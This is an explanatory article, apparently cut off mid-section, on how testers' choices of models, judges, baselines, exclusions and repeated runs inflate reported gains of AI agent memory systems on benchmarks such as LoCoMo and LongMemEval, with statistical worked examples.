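# Researcher degrees of freedom in evaluating agent scaffolds and memory systems

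## What is being tested, and what choices does the tester have?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers add a memory system, which is software that stores past interactions and returns some of them to the model later. They usually argue for their system by comparing its benchmark score with those of rivals. That score depends on the system, but also on many decisions by whoever ran the test, such as which model answers, who marks the answers, and which questions count. Methodologists call such decisions researcher degrees of freedom when more than one option would have been defensible.

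In a typical case, *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) reported that the company Mem0's memory system achieved a 26% relative improvement over OpenAI's memory, the feature built into ChatGPT. The two systems had 66.88% and 52.90% of their answers marked correct, a gap of 14 percentage points, which is about 26% of 52.90. The same table shows that the model scored 72.90% when given the entire conversation and no memory system, a result the headline claim leaves out. Mem0 was much faster, though, with 95% of its answers arriving within 1.44 seconds, against about 17 seconds for the full conversation.

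OpenAI's memory feature had no API, so the team pasted whole conversations into ChatGPT, asked it to save memories with their timestamps, and gave GPT-4o-mini all the saved memories as context for each question. Most of the saved memories had no timestamps. On questions about dates and the order of events, OpenAI's memory scored 21.71% and Mem0 scored 55.51%. Those questions make up 321 of the 1,540 in the test and account for about 7 points of Mem0's 14-point gain. Half of the gain may therefore be due to missing dates, and whether that counts as a weakness of OpenAI's memory or of the way the team extracted it is a matter of judgement.

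### Following one fact through an agent

An agent's scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the loop that calls the model again after each step, and the rules for what stays in its context window (the text a model can take in at once). Many papers call it a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run in which the scaffold assembles the prompt, routes tool calls, handles errors, compresses the record as it grows and decides when to stop. Each of these steps changes what the model sees next, so a benchmark score always measures the model and scaffold together. The memory system is part of the scaffold.

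Chhikara and colleagues explain their memory system with a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks for dinner ideas in a later session. When the first message arrives, a language model reads it along with a summary of the conversation and the last ten or so messages, and writes out any facts worth keeping. The system converts each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings lie close together, and retrieves the ten stored memories nearest to it. The language model then compares the fact with those memories and either adds it, uses it to extend an existing memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. These steps make up the write path, which finishes before the user asks about dinner.

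A short sentence about the user's diet remains in storage. The dinner question starts the read path. The system embeds the question, finds the stored memories closest to it and pastes them into the prompt, up to a limit called the retrieval budget, or k. Testers count this limit in items or in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then uses the retrieved memories to answer.

If it suggests chicken, the fault could lie at any of these steps. The extraction step may have passed over the remark as small talk, or a later message may have triggered its deletion. The search may have ranked old memories of restaurants above it. Or the right memory may have been in the prompt and the model ignored it. This last case is plausible. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models only the passages they needed, and still found that the format of those passages and the reading instructions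 changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to ten points.

### The questions

LoCoMo is the older of two question sets that recur throughout this literature. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave each model-driven character a persona and a timeline of life events, let the characters chat in pairs over many sessions, and had people check and edit the conversations. The version in common use has ten conversations, which *MemORAI* (2026) describes as a curated subset of a larger release. Published counts of their average length range from 16,000 to 26,000 tokens.

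The ten conversations come with 1,986 questions. *MemMark* (2026) breaks them down into 841 single-hop questions (one passage holds the answer), 282 multi-hop (the answer needs several passages), 321 temporal, 96 open-domain (the answer also needs general knowledge) and 446 adversarial (the conversation doesn't contain the answer, and the right response is to say so). Most testers drop the adversarial group, which leaves the 1,540. Chhikara and colleagues did so because the data lacked reference answers for it, and as recently as October 2026, *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) followed the 1,540-question protocol as standard. Under this convention, a system loses no points for inventing an answer when the conversation doesn't contain one. Other testers keep the group. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) awards a point only if the reply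 contains the phrase "no information available".

LoCoMo's categories are also easy to mix up. Three of the four category headings in the Mem0 results table look swapped. The overall scores for Mem0, Zep (a commercial rival) and OpenAI come out right to the second decimal only if the "open domain" column is weighted by the 841 single-hop questions, the "single hop" column by the 282 multi-hop questions, and the "multi-hop" column by the 96 open-domain questions. The temporal column fits as labelled, so the arithmetic about missing dates still holds, but anyone quoting Mem0's "single-hop" result from that table is probably quoting its multi-hop result.

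Wu and colleagues wrote 500 questions for LongMemEval and built a separate chat history for each. The user reveals the evidence in passing while asking for ordinary help. For example, a user asking about car insurance mentions having bought a car. The sessions containing evidence are placed at random among unrelated ones. In the S version, which most testers use, a history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens; a longer version has 500 sessions. The questions cover facts from a single session, facts spread over several sessions, changes in the user's circumstances, and the timing of events. Thirty of them contain a false premise that the system should reject. The system always receives its question after the last session.

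LongMemEval-S has 500 histories with one question each. LoCoMo has three times as many questions (1,540) but only ten histories, so each history is used for about 154 questions. A system that gets one speaker's job or home town wrong can therefore miss several answers, and in that sense LoCoMo is a smaller test than its question count suggests.

### The marking and the baselines

Free-form answers are hard to mark by machine. Older measures such as F1 count the words an answer shares with the answer key, so a wrong answer can score well. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of "Alice is born in July", which overlaps heavily with "Alice was born in March" but is false. The usual remedy is an LLM judge, a language model that marks each answer right or wrong against the key. Wu and colleagues found that their judge, a version of GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

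But that figure applies to one judge with one set of instructions. Chhikara and colleagues told their judge to be generous and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the key. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026), a controlled study of memory evaluation, used GPT-4o-mini and asked only whether the response contained the correct information. A vague answer could pass under the first instructions and fail under the second.

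The tester also chooses baselines to compare a score against. The simplest gives the model only the question, which measures how much it can guess. On LongMemEval-S, Wang found that GPT-4o-mini got 2.2% this way, and 3.2% with about 5,000 tokens of randomly chosen history, so adding text to the prompt helps little unless it is the right text. The full-context baseline gives the model the whole history and no memory system. Verbatim retrieval, which many papers call RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), stores the raw text in chunks and returns those most similar to the question, without a model rewriting anything. This makes it a natural baseline for a system like Mem0, whose write path does that rewriting. Testers usually also include a few competing memory systems.

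"Verbatim retrieval" covers many different baselines. Chhikara and colleagues tried fourteen versions, retrieving one or two chunks of 128 to 8,192 tokens, and scores ranged from 36.84% to 60.97%. That 24-point spread is larger than the 14-point gain in the headline. To their credit, they published all fourteen results and compared Mem0 with the best. But they stopped at two chunks because they reasoned that more would cover the whole conversation. That is roughly true of 8,192-token chunks but not of 128-token chunks, since three of those total only 384 tokens.

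Papers also reuse baselines from earlier work. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) took its comparison set from an earlier system, Nemori, including a verbatim baseline with 4,096-token chunks. In the Mem0 runs with a single chunk, 4,096 tokens scored lowest of the seven chunk sizes.

### Choices without dishonesty

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). One of its examples is reaction times, where researchers commonly discard responses that are too fast to be genuine. In about 30 articles from one journal, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them, including the one that happens to produce the hoped-for result. Simmons and colleagues attribute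 such choices to ambiguity combined with the wish for a finding, not to malice. In their simulations, four ordinary choices together raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Let y be the data, φ the full set of analysis choices and T the resulting test. In a preregistered study, researchers deposit the design in advance, so they compute T(y; φ) with φ already settled. Someone fishing for a result computes T(y; φ) for many values of φ and publishes the best one. Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers were doing neither and were instead computing T(y; φ(y)). These researchers run a single test and hide no others, but they make their analysis choices after seeing the data. Each choice is reasonable, but different data would have led them to other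 choices that looked just as reasonable.

Developing an agent involves many choices that depend on earlier results. A team tuning a memory system on LoCoMo might do badly on temporal questions at first, so it adds dates to the stored facts and tries again. If it had done badly on multi-hop questions instead, it would have raised the retrieval budget. Either change is sensible, but the baseline gets no similar improvements because nobody is reading through its mistakes. Even though the team never ran twenty versions and hid nineteen of them, its final configuration probably suits the 1,540 questions it was tuned on better than it would suit a fresh set.

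Gelman and Loken say that multiple possible paths through an analysis would do little harm where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. A memory system that beat a well-built baseline by 30 points would not owe its lead to a few choices by the tester. But agent evaluation has a further difficulty that the psychology examples mostly lack. The concern in those examples is that the effect does not exist, whereas an agent's gain may be real for the configuration tested and vanish under another that is just as reasonable, for instance when the baseline gets a better embedding model. Testing on more questions reduces noise but does not solve this problem.

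The tester's main choices are the configuration, the metric and the test turn, meaning the point at which the tester questions or scores the system. The tester also makes choices about runs, exclusions and baselines.

| Head | Choice | Options in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Answering model | GPT-4o-mini; Claude Haiku 4.5; Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Configuration | Model that writes the memories | The answering model; a stronger one, run once |
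| Configuration | Embedding model | A small open model; a paid cloud model |
| Configuration | What the store holds | Raw chunks of various sizes; extracted facts |
| Configuration | Retrieval budget | 1 or 2 items; 10 items |
| Configuration | Answering prompt | Free-form; a limit of five or six words |
| Metric | Measure | Word overlap; share of answers a judge accepts |
| Metric | Judge | Various models, with lenient or strict instructions |
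| Test turn | Moment of questioning | Right after storage; hours later |
| Runs | Repetitions | One pass; three passes of the judge; ten runs |
| Exclusions | What to leave out | Adversarial questions; crashed runs |
| Baselines | What to compare with | Full context; verbatim retrieval; rival systems |

Some rows look more innocent than they are. Chhikara and colleagues noticed that searches in Zep often failed right after the system had stored a conversation, and that identical searches several hours later did considerably better. A tester who never waits will get a lower score for Zep without having done anything improper. As for exclusions, 12 of the 100 Mem0 runs in Wang's study crashed, and Wang left them out instead of counting them as wrong, noting that this may slightly favour Mem0. One complete set of answers to the table is a specification. With just two options per row the table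 already allows 4,096 of them, and a typical paper reports a handful. (Running every reasonable one is known as a multiverse analysis.)

### Which choices have to stay fixed?

What is being tested depends on the claim. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two language models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the difference is evidence about the models, at least within that scaffold. If each ran in an agent built and tuned around it, the difference is evidence about two complete systems, and how much of it is due to the models is unknown. If the tester instead varies the surroundings of one model or system according to a list drawn up beforehand, the result is evidence about robustness.

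A tester first has to decide what is being compared, which Zhu and colleagues call the candidate. When the candidate is a model, the prompts, planning, memory and tool handling are test conditions and must be the same for every model. When the candidate is a whole agent, those parts belong to the candidate and may differ, while the tasks, scoring and resource limits stay the same. A robustness test keeps the candidate fixed and varies the declared conditions around it. Rewording the prompt therefore tests the robustness of a model, but if the prompt is part of the agent under test, rewording it produces a different agent. Any systematic difference that is neither part of the candidate nor a condition declared to vary is a confound.

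Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a common scaffold is never neutral. It may suit one family of models better than another, so the result holds only for that scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept a single locked scaffold as a valid design, but they also offer a second design, in which the tester varies models and scaffolds together in a grid and reports how much of the variation in results is due to each.

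Claims about memory are usually narrower than claims about a model or a whole system, because only one component is being tested. The tester therefore has to hold more fixed. *Memadapter* (2026) compares five memory systems with the same embedding model and retrieval budget, so neither can explain a difference between them. Switching off forgetting in one of the five was still a judgement call, since that system's designers presumably wanted the feature. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* isolates a smaller piece by having its new system and the rival Nemori answer from the same store of memories, which rules out the write path as an explanation and leaves the read path.

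Mem0's comparison with OpenAI fits none of these designs well. It changes too much at once to test one component, because the two sides differ in how they write memories, how they select them and how many tokens the answering model reads. It also falls short as a test of two products because it leaves out half of ChatGPT, whose users do not paste in a finished transcript and carry the saved memories over to another model. The 26% does support the narrower claim that GPT-4o-mini answered more of these 1,540 questions from Mem0's memories than from those ChatGPT saved from a pasted conversation.

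## How does choosing among results inflate a gain?

A tester can hold all the right things fixed and still report too large a gain, simply by measuring several times and publishing the best result. Any measured gain has two parts:

measured gain = true gain + noise

A measured gain includes noise from the particular questions in the test, the randomness in the model's answers and the judge's mistakes. This noise raises the result about as often as it lowers it, so a single measurement is right on average if the tester planned it in advance and reports it regardless of the outcome. The best of several measurements is too high on average, because picking the highest favors results that noise has raised.

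Suppose a system has no true gain, and noise shifts each measurement up or down by 3 points with equal probability. A single measurement averages zero. If the tester measures twice and keeps the better result, that result is +3 unless both measurements are −3, which happens one time in four, so the kept result averages +1.5. With three measurements, it averages +2.25. The system appears to help even though the tester falsified none of the measurements.

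### Four choices in a psychology lab

Simmons and colleagues estimated this inflation for psychology experiments. They generated 15,000 random samples in which the treatment had no effect, usually with 20 people per group, and analysed each one in several ways. They counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05, meaning a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs one planned test gets a false positive in 5% of samples. Each choice below raises that rate by itself. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent from agent testing.

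| Choice | False-positive rate | Similar choice in an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Test two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Word overlap or a judge's verdict |
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Add runs only when the first ones show no gain |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | Break the results down by question category |
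| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% | Try several configurations and report one |

Combining the choices raises the false-positive rate to 14.4% for the top two, 30.9% for the top three, and 60.7% for all four. A stricter threshold helps only partly. With all four choices, 21.5% of samples still produced a p-value below 0.01.

A researcher can combine the options for the four choices into up to 72 analyses of the same data. About 18 independent tests would give the same 60.7% false-positive rate, so the 72 analyses overlap a great deal.

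Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with a real experiment. Students who heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who heard a control song (p = 0.040). The short write-up left out a third song, most of the survey questions, and the team's checks of the results after every ten or so participants. It also included only the analysis that controlled for the age of each student's father, without which p was 0.33.

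### Twenty-four ways to measure nothing

In another invented example, with numbers closer to those of a real agent test, a memory system is truly no better than its baseline. The team tries it in four configurations, scores it with two metrics and tests it at three turns, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 specifications. Each measured difference has a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly what chance produces when two systems with unrelated errors each answer 500 questions with about 60% accuracy.

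If the noise in the 24 specifications were independent, the largest difference would average 1.95 standard deviations above zero, or 5.8 points. In a one-sided test, any difference above 4.9 points is significant at the 0.05 level, so the typical best result would be significant. The chance that at least one of the 24 is significant is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

The table shows how the bias grows with the number of specifications. The last column is for an assumed correlation of 0.8 between any two specifications.

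| Specifications tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Chance of at least one p < 0.05, if independent | Expected best, if independent | Expected best, if correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 19% | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 56% | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 1.95 | 71% | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |

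The first few extra specifications inflate the gain the most. Going from one specification to four adds 3.1 points, while going from 24 to 100 adds only 1.7. A team that tried only a few settings can therefore still report an inflated gain.

Real specifications are correlated, which reduces the bias. If every pair of the 24 has the same correlation r, the noise in each result is the sum of a part shared by all 24, with a standard deviation of 3 × √r, and a separate part, with a standard deviation of 3 × √(1 − r). The shared part moves all the results together, so picking the largest inflates the gain only through the separate part, and the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8 that factor is 0.447, and the expected maximum falls from 5.8 points to 2.6. The chance that at least one result reaches p < 0.05 falls from 71% to about 20%, which is still four times the nominal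 5%.

Even 2.6 points matters. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls improvements of 2 to 3 points common in comparisons of such systems.

The overlap has several causes. The specifications usually use the same questions, and a question that is hard under one is hard under most. In LoCoMo they also share the same ten conversations. Different metrics are computed from the same answers. A retrieval budget of 20 items returns everything that a budget of 10 would. And if the team ran the baseline once, the same lucky or unlucky baseline score goes into every comparison.

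Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much difference the overlap makes. They had built Orcetra, an AutoML system (software that searches for the best predictive model for a table of data), which scored dozens of candidate models on the test set and reported the best. A standard formula for independent noise gave a resulting bias of up to 1.30 points of accuracy, but the bias they measured was 0.27 points, about a fifth of that. They attribute the difference mainly to the shared test rows, though they note that the two figures measure slightly different things. The independent formula will probably overstate the bias on a real benchmark, perhaps by a lot.

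But correlation also makes agreement among specifications weaker evidence. In the invented example, the shared part of the noise has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and trying other settings does not average it away. If that noise happens to be favorable, nearly all 24 specifications will show a gain, even though together they are closer to one measurement repeated 24 times than to 24 independent ones.

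The example also assumed that every specification has the same true gain. Usually some configurations really are better, and then the best result is partly luck and partly merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the split. Let s be the standard deviation of the true differences between candidates, and e the standard deviation of each candidate's own noise. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the other candidates is

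s² / (s² + e²)

If both are 3 points, half of the lead is real. In one set of experiments, where a language model proposed new instructions for itself and scores on 16 questions determined which to keep, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real.

### Tuning one side only

Agent papers often compare a new system that its developers have adjusted many times with a baseline that they ran once. In the invented example, suppose the 3 points of noise come equally from both sides, about 2.1 points each. The team tries 24 settings of the new system, with independent noise, and runs the baseline once. The best of the 24 scores will be about 4.1 points too high on average, while the baseline's score will be right on average, so a system with no advantage will show an average gain of about 4.1 points. If the team also reported the best of 24 tries for the baseline, both scores would rise by the same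 amount on average and the expected gap would be zero.

Tuning a system more than its baseline gives it real improvements that the baseline misses, as well as selection luck. In the Mem0 team's comparison with the best of its fourteen verbatim baselines, however, selection luck favoured the baseline.

Zhang and Zhao's own system, Orcetra, benefited from both kinds of unfairness. It beat two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets, and the head-to-head test against FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. But FLAML and AutoGluon chose their models on training data and used the test set once, whereas Orcetra reported its best test score. Orcetra also took a median of 120 seconds per dataset when the limit was 60.

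Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults, choosing on the test set and unequal computing time, and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's win rate on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either rival. The new runs also recorded what the old selection rule would have reported, so Zhang and Zhao could separate the two causes. Choosing on the test set accounted for 4.8 points of the win rate, and they attribute most of the rest of the drop to unequal computing time.

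The tiny p-value doesn't rule out bias. The test checks only whether one system wins more often than chance would allow, and a bias that favours the same system on every dataset will easily produce a low one. The bias didn't have to be large, because Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was 0.10 points.

### Development data and test data

Tuning is still legitimate, and the usual safeguard is to split the questions into a development set and a test set. The team tries whatever configurations it likes on the development set, picks one, and scores it once on the test set. In the example with 24 independent specifications, the winner would show a gain of about 5.8 points on the development questions and, on average, no gain on the test questions. The test score is fair because its noise did not affect the choice.

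This works only if the team doesn't use the test set to make decisions. If the team sees a poor test score, changes the retrieval budget and tests again, the test questions have become development questions. Zhang and Zhao suggest tracing how often a number computed from the test set feeds into code that makes a decision, and say the answer must be one.

Human decisions can also inflate a gain. Jarmak gives the example of dropping tasks from a comparison of agents. A tester may reasonably exclude tasks on which the agent never used the tool under test, but has to set that rule before seeing which agent won. Otherwise the tester can choose the result by choosing which tasks to exclude.

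Hu and Tang measured how much higher a system scores on the questions used to tune it than on other questions. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for up to twenty rounds. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 when the loop used 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

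The reported gains were most illusory when the loop started from instructions that were already good, as a developer's usually are. With 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 points at sorting questions by type and 14.1 points at sorting bank customers' requests. On fresh questions, the first task showed a loss of 2.2 points and the second showed no gain. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the gains on fresh questions were 4.3 and 1.8.

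Keeping a change whenever it scores better is one cause of inflated gains. Suppose a change truly lowers a score by 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. By Hu and Tang's formula for this case, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect will be 4.6 points too high on average, so the team will record an average gain of about 1.6 points for a harmful change.

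It is less clear whether noisy selection also leads to worse systems. In Hu and Tang's loops on the question-sorting task, more selection questions produced larger real gains. But with GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts automatically, the real gain was no larger with 256 questions than with 16. On the bank requests, using only 16 questions distorted GEPA's reported gain far more than it hurt the system. GEPA's own score on those questions showed an 18.8-point improvement when the real one was 1.2.

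Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on only 64 unused questions, which removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. They tested classification and school mathematics, not agents. They expect the overstatement to be larger for systems whose runs vary more, as long as the extra noise differs between candidates.

Holding out test questions is hard when evaluating memory systems. LoCoMo's questions about one conversation all depend on the same facts, so tuning and test questions have to come from different conversations. Using five conversations for tuning would leave only five for the test.

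### Many teams, one test set

A team that tests only once may still report an inflated score, because earlier teams have already used the same test set to choose their settings. Most memory papers report results on the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions, and each new team copies the settings that scored well in earlier papers and changes them a little. Those settings scored well partly because they happened to suit these particular questions, so the new team's score benefits from the same luck. Over time, the benchmark score increasingly measures fit to the 1,540 questions and becomes a worse guide to how a system would do on new ones.

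Selection also happens between whole projects. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, point out that a researcher may try several ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising, or choose the metric or dataset in the same way. The statistical tests in the published paper don't account for the abandoned ideas. If 24 teams each tried one worthless idea and only the best result was published, the reported gain would be the same 5.8 points of luck as in the invented example, even though no team had done anything unusual.

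Inflation builds up more slowly on larger test sets. In Hu and Tang's loops, after 11 to 20 rounds of reuse, the accumulated excess was 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. By this pattern LoCoMo's 1,540 questions should be fairly safe, though less safe than 1,540 unrelated questions would be, because they cover only ten conversations.

Hu and Tang note that luck in the current best version's score also puts every challenger at a disadvantage, so a slightly better challenger may lose. On a public benchmark, a new system that reports a single, unselected run will tend to look worse than it is against a record picked from many runs, which gives its developers a reason to select from just as many.

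### Private entries on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of testing several versions and publishing only the winner's result involves language models rather than memory systems. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants there at once and make public only the rating of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on the separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who made them. Several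 of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

They argue that each rating is a noisy estimate, so the highest of N ratings is on average higher than a single one, even if all the variants are equally good. They give inconsistent sizes for this effect in their simulation, about 100 rating points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

They also tried it on the site by entering the same model as if it were two. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

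Arena, the organisation that runs the site, published a reply disputing much of this. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and had nothing to do with real Arena data. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises a rating by about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. It also said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any company test as many variants as capacity allows. It attributed the gap between the two ratings of the model entered twice to noise, because their uncertainty ranges overlap.

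Arena is right about that gap, but picking the best variant can inflate a score through ordinary noise alone. The two sides' figures are also closer than they look. The expected maximum of 50 draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so Arena's 11 points imply noise of about 5 rating points per variant. The ratings of the model entered twice had margins of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% ranges, the noise was nearer 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 20. The size of the effect depends largely on the number of votes when the best variant is chosen. A gain of 100 points would require variants that really differ in quality.

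Arena counts real differences in its favour, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why the other ratings should stay hidden. In its first response on social media, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, similarly objected that this skipped the main issue, which was that a company could submit dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

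The strongest part of Arena's reply is the fresh votes. They serve as a test set because they arrive after the company has chosen which variant to release. If the early votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve the bias. Arena said that when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release. LoCoMo and LongMemEval don't get new questions, so a lucky score on either stays inflated.

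## Which settings decide whether a memory system beats its baseline?

Even if selection explains none of a gain, the gain may still come more from some other setting than from the memory system. A tester can check this by changing one setting, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing whether the winner stays the same.

In Wang's MemDelta study (June 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered LongMemEval-S questions under seven strategies that differed in what the model received besides the question.

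| What the answering model received | Work to store one history | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 500 | 2.2% |
| About 5,000 tokens of random chunks | None | 500 | 3.2% |
| The full history, about 115,000 tokens | None | 500 | 49.8% |
| Ten chunks found with MiniLM, a small open embedding model | Embedding only | 500 | 47.2% |
| Ten chunks found with an OpenAI embedding model | Embedding only: 1 minute, $0.01 | 500 | 53.4% |
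| Notes the model wrote itself, up to 4,096 tokens | About 250 model calls, 90 minutes, $0.34 | 100 | 42.0% |
| Ten memories from Mem0 | Over 1,000 calls, 120 minutes, at least $0.50 | 88 | 72.7% |

Each comparison changes one thing. The two strategies with ten chunks, for example, run identical code and differ only in the embedding model. One judge grades every strategy with the same instructions, so if it is equally lenient to all of them, the differences between their scores stay the same.

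Because the strategies answer the same questions, Wang could use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one strategy gets right and the other gets wrong. Two equally good strategies should each get about half of those right, so a lopsided split is evidence of a real difference. Full context beat MiniLM retrieval by 2.6 points, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34).

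The bottom two rows cover fewer questions because those strategies are expensive. Wang ran them on only the first 100 questions in the benchmark, which is ordered by question type. Of these, 70 ask about something the user said in one session and 30 need several sessions. The reported 5.2-point gap between MiniLM retrieval and the self-written notes is therefore misleading, because MiniLM retrieval was scored on 500 questions. It scored 75.7% on the first type and 24.1% on the second, or about 60% in the same mix, so its lead over the notes is nearer 18 points.

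### The embedding model

On the 88 questions where Mem0 finished, it answered 64 correctly (72.7%). Retrieval with MiniLM embeddings answered 54 correctly (61.4%), so Mem0 led by 11 points. When the same retrieval code used OpenAI's embedding model, it answered 65 correctly (73.9%), and Mem0 lost by one question.

One question was about the length of the user's daily commute. MiniLM retrieved a passage from another context that mentioned "an hour each way", and the model gave that answer. The OpenAI embeddings retrieved the passage with the correct answer, 45 minutes.

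The 90% interval for the difference between Mem0 and retrieval runs from Mem0 being 10.8 points worse to 8.4 points better, so the near-tie does not show that they are equally good. Testing on only 88 questions also exaggerated the effect of the embedding model. OpenAI's model beat MiniLM by 12.5 points on those questions but by 6.2 points on all 500 (p = 0.004). Its advantage was largest on the two question types that Mem0 was tested on. It did 10 points worse than MiniLM on questions about the user's preferences and 5.4 points worse on questions about the assistant's own statements.

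Mem0 therefore has results on only two of the six question types. The missing types include questions about changes in the user's circumstances and the timing of events, where a system that rewrites facts might do best. The 12 crashed runs that Wang excluded were also unevenly spread, with 10 of them on the 30 multi-session questions. The embeddings match only roughly, since Mem0 used an older OpenAI model than the baseline.

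Wang estimated from a pilot of five histories that Mem0 cost about 50 times as much as the retrieval method it tied with. That ratio applies to LongMemEval, where each history serves a single question. In *HEAMS*, a test framework for memory systems, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) found that Mem0's total running time, including storage, was 813 seconds per question on LongMemEval and 3.2 seconds on LoCoMo, where many questions share each conversation. A user who consults the same memories every day is closer to the LoCoMo case, although each new conversation adds to the cost.

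In *Memory Tax* (October 2026), He, Zhoubian and colleagues found that the embedding model mattered less in a stronger pipeline. Their baseline combined embedding search with keyword search, then passed the candidates to a reranker, a model that rereads them and sorts them by relevance. Across five embedding models, accuracy on LongMemEval-S ranged only from 74.6% to 78.2% with Qwen3.6-27B answering. MiniLM came last, 3 points below their default. Keyword search and reranking probably recover many passages that a weak embedding model misses. Wang's design cannot detect such interactions, because each comparison changes one setting and keeps the others at their starting values.

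### The answering model

Wang repeated the comparison between full context and MiniLM retrieval with two other models.

| Answering model | Questions | Retrieval | Full context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% | −30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% | +14.0 |

A paper that used only one of these models would report a tie, a heavy loss for full context or a clear win for full context. Sonnet's result comes mostly from refusals. On 188 of the 300 questions, it replied that it could not see the information, even though the history in its prompt contained the answer. With the history cut to about 47,000 tokens, it refused less often and scored 38%, still well behind retrieval's 61% on the same 100 questions. If a team had used Sonnet to compare a memory system only with full context, almost any working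 search would have looked like a 30-point improvement.

The three models answered different sets of questions, and question type affects the results. GPT-4o-mini did 12.7 points better with full context on multi-session questions and 26.7 points worse on preferences. But its scores by type imply a tie on the mix of questions that Gemini answered, so Gemini's 14 points look like a real difference between models. The mix can't plausibly explain Sonnet's collapse either.

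All three models are old or small by late 2026, but the choice of model still matters among newer ones. In He and colleagues' results on LongMemEval-S, full context trailed a single round of retrieval by 11.6 points with Qwen3.5-4B and by 9.2 with Qwen3.6-27B. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna, full context led by 2.0 points on a subset of 100 questions. The researchers also built memories with one model and had other models answer from them. Changing the answering model affected the scores of many systems more than it affected the score of plain retrieval.

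### The retrieval budget

Papers often give every system the same k, the number of items retrieved, which can be unfair because one system's items may hold much more text than another's. Suppose a 100,000-token history is split into 200 chunks of 500 tokens, and a memory system condenses the same history into 1,000 facts of 20 tokens each. With k = 10, the model reads 5,000 tokens of chunks but only 200 tokens of facts.

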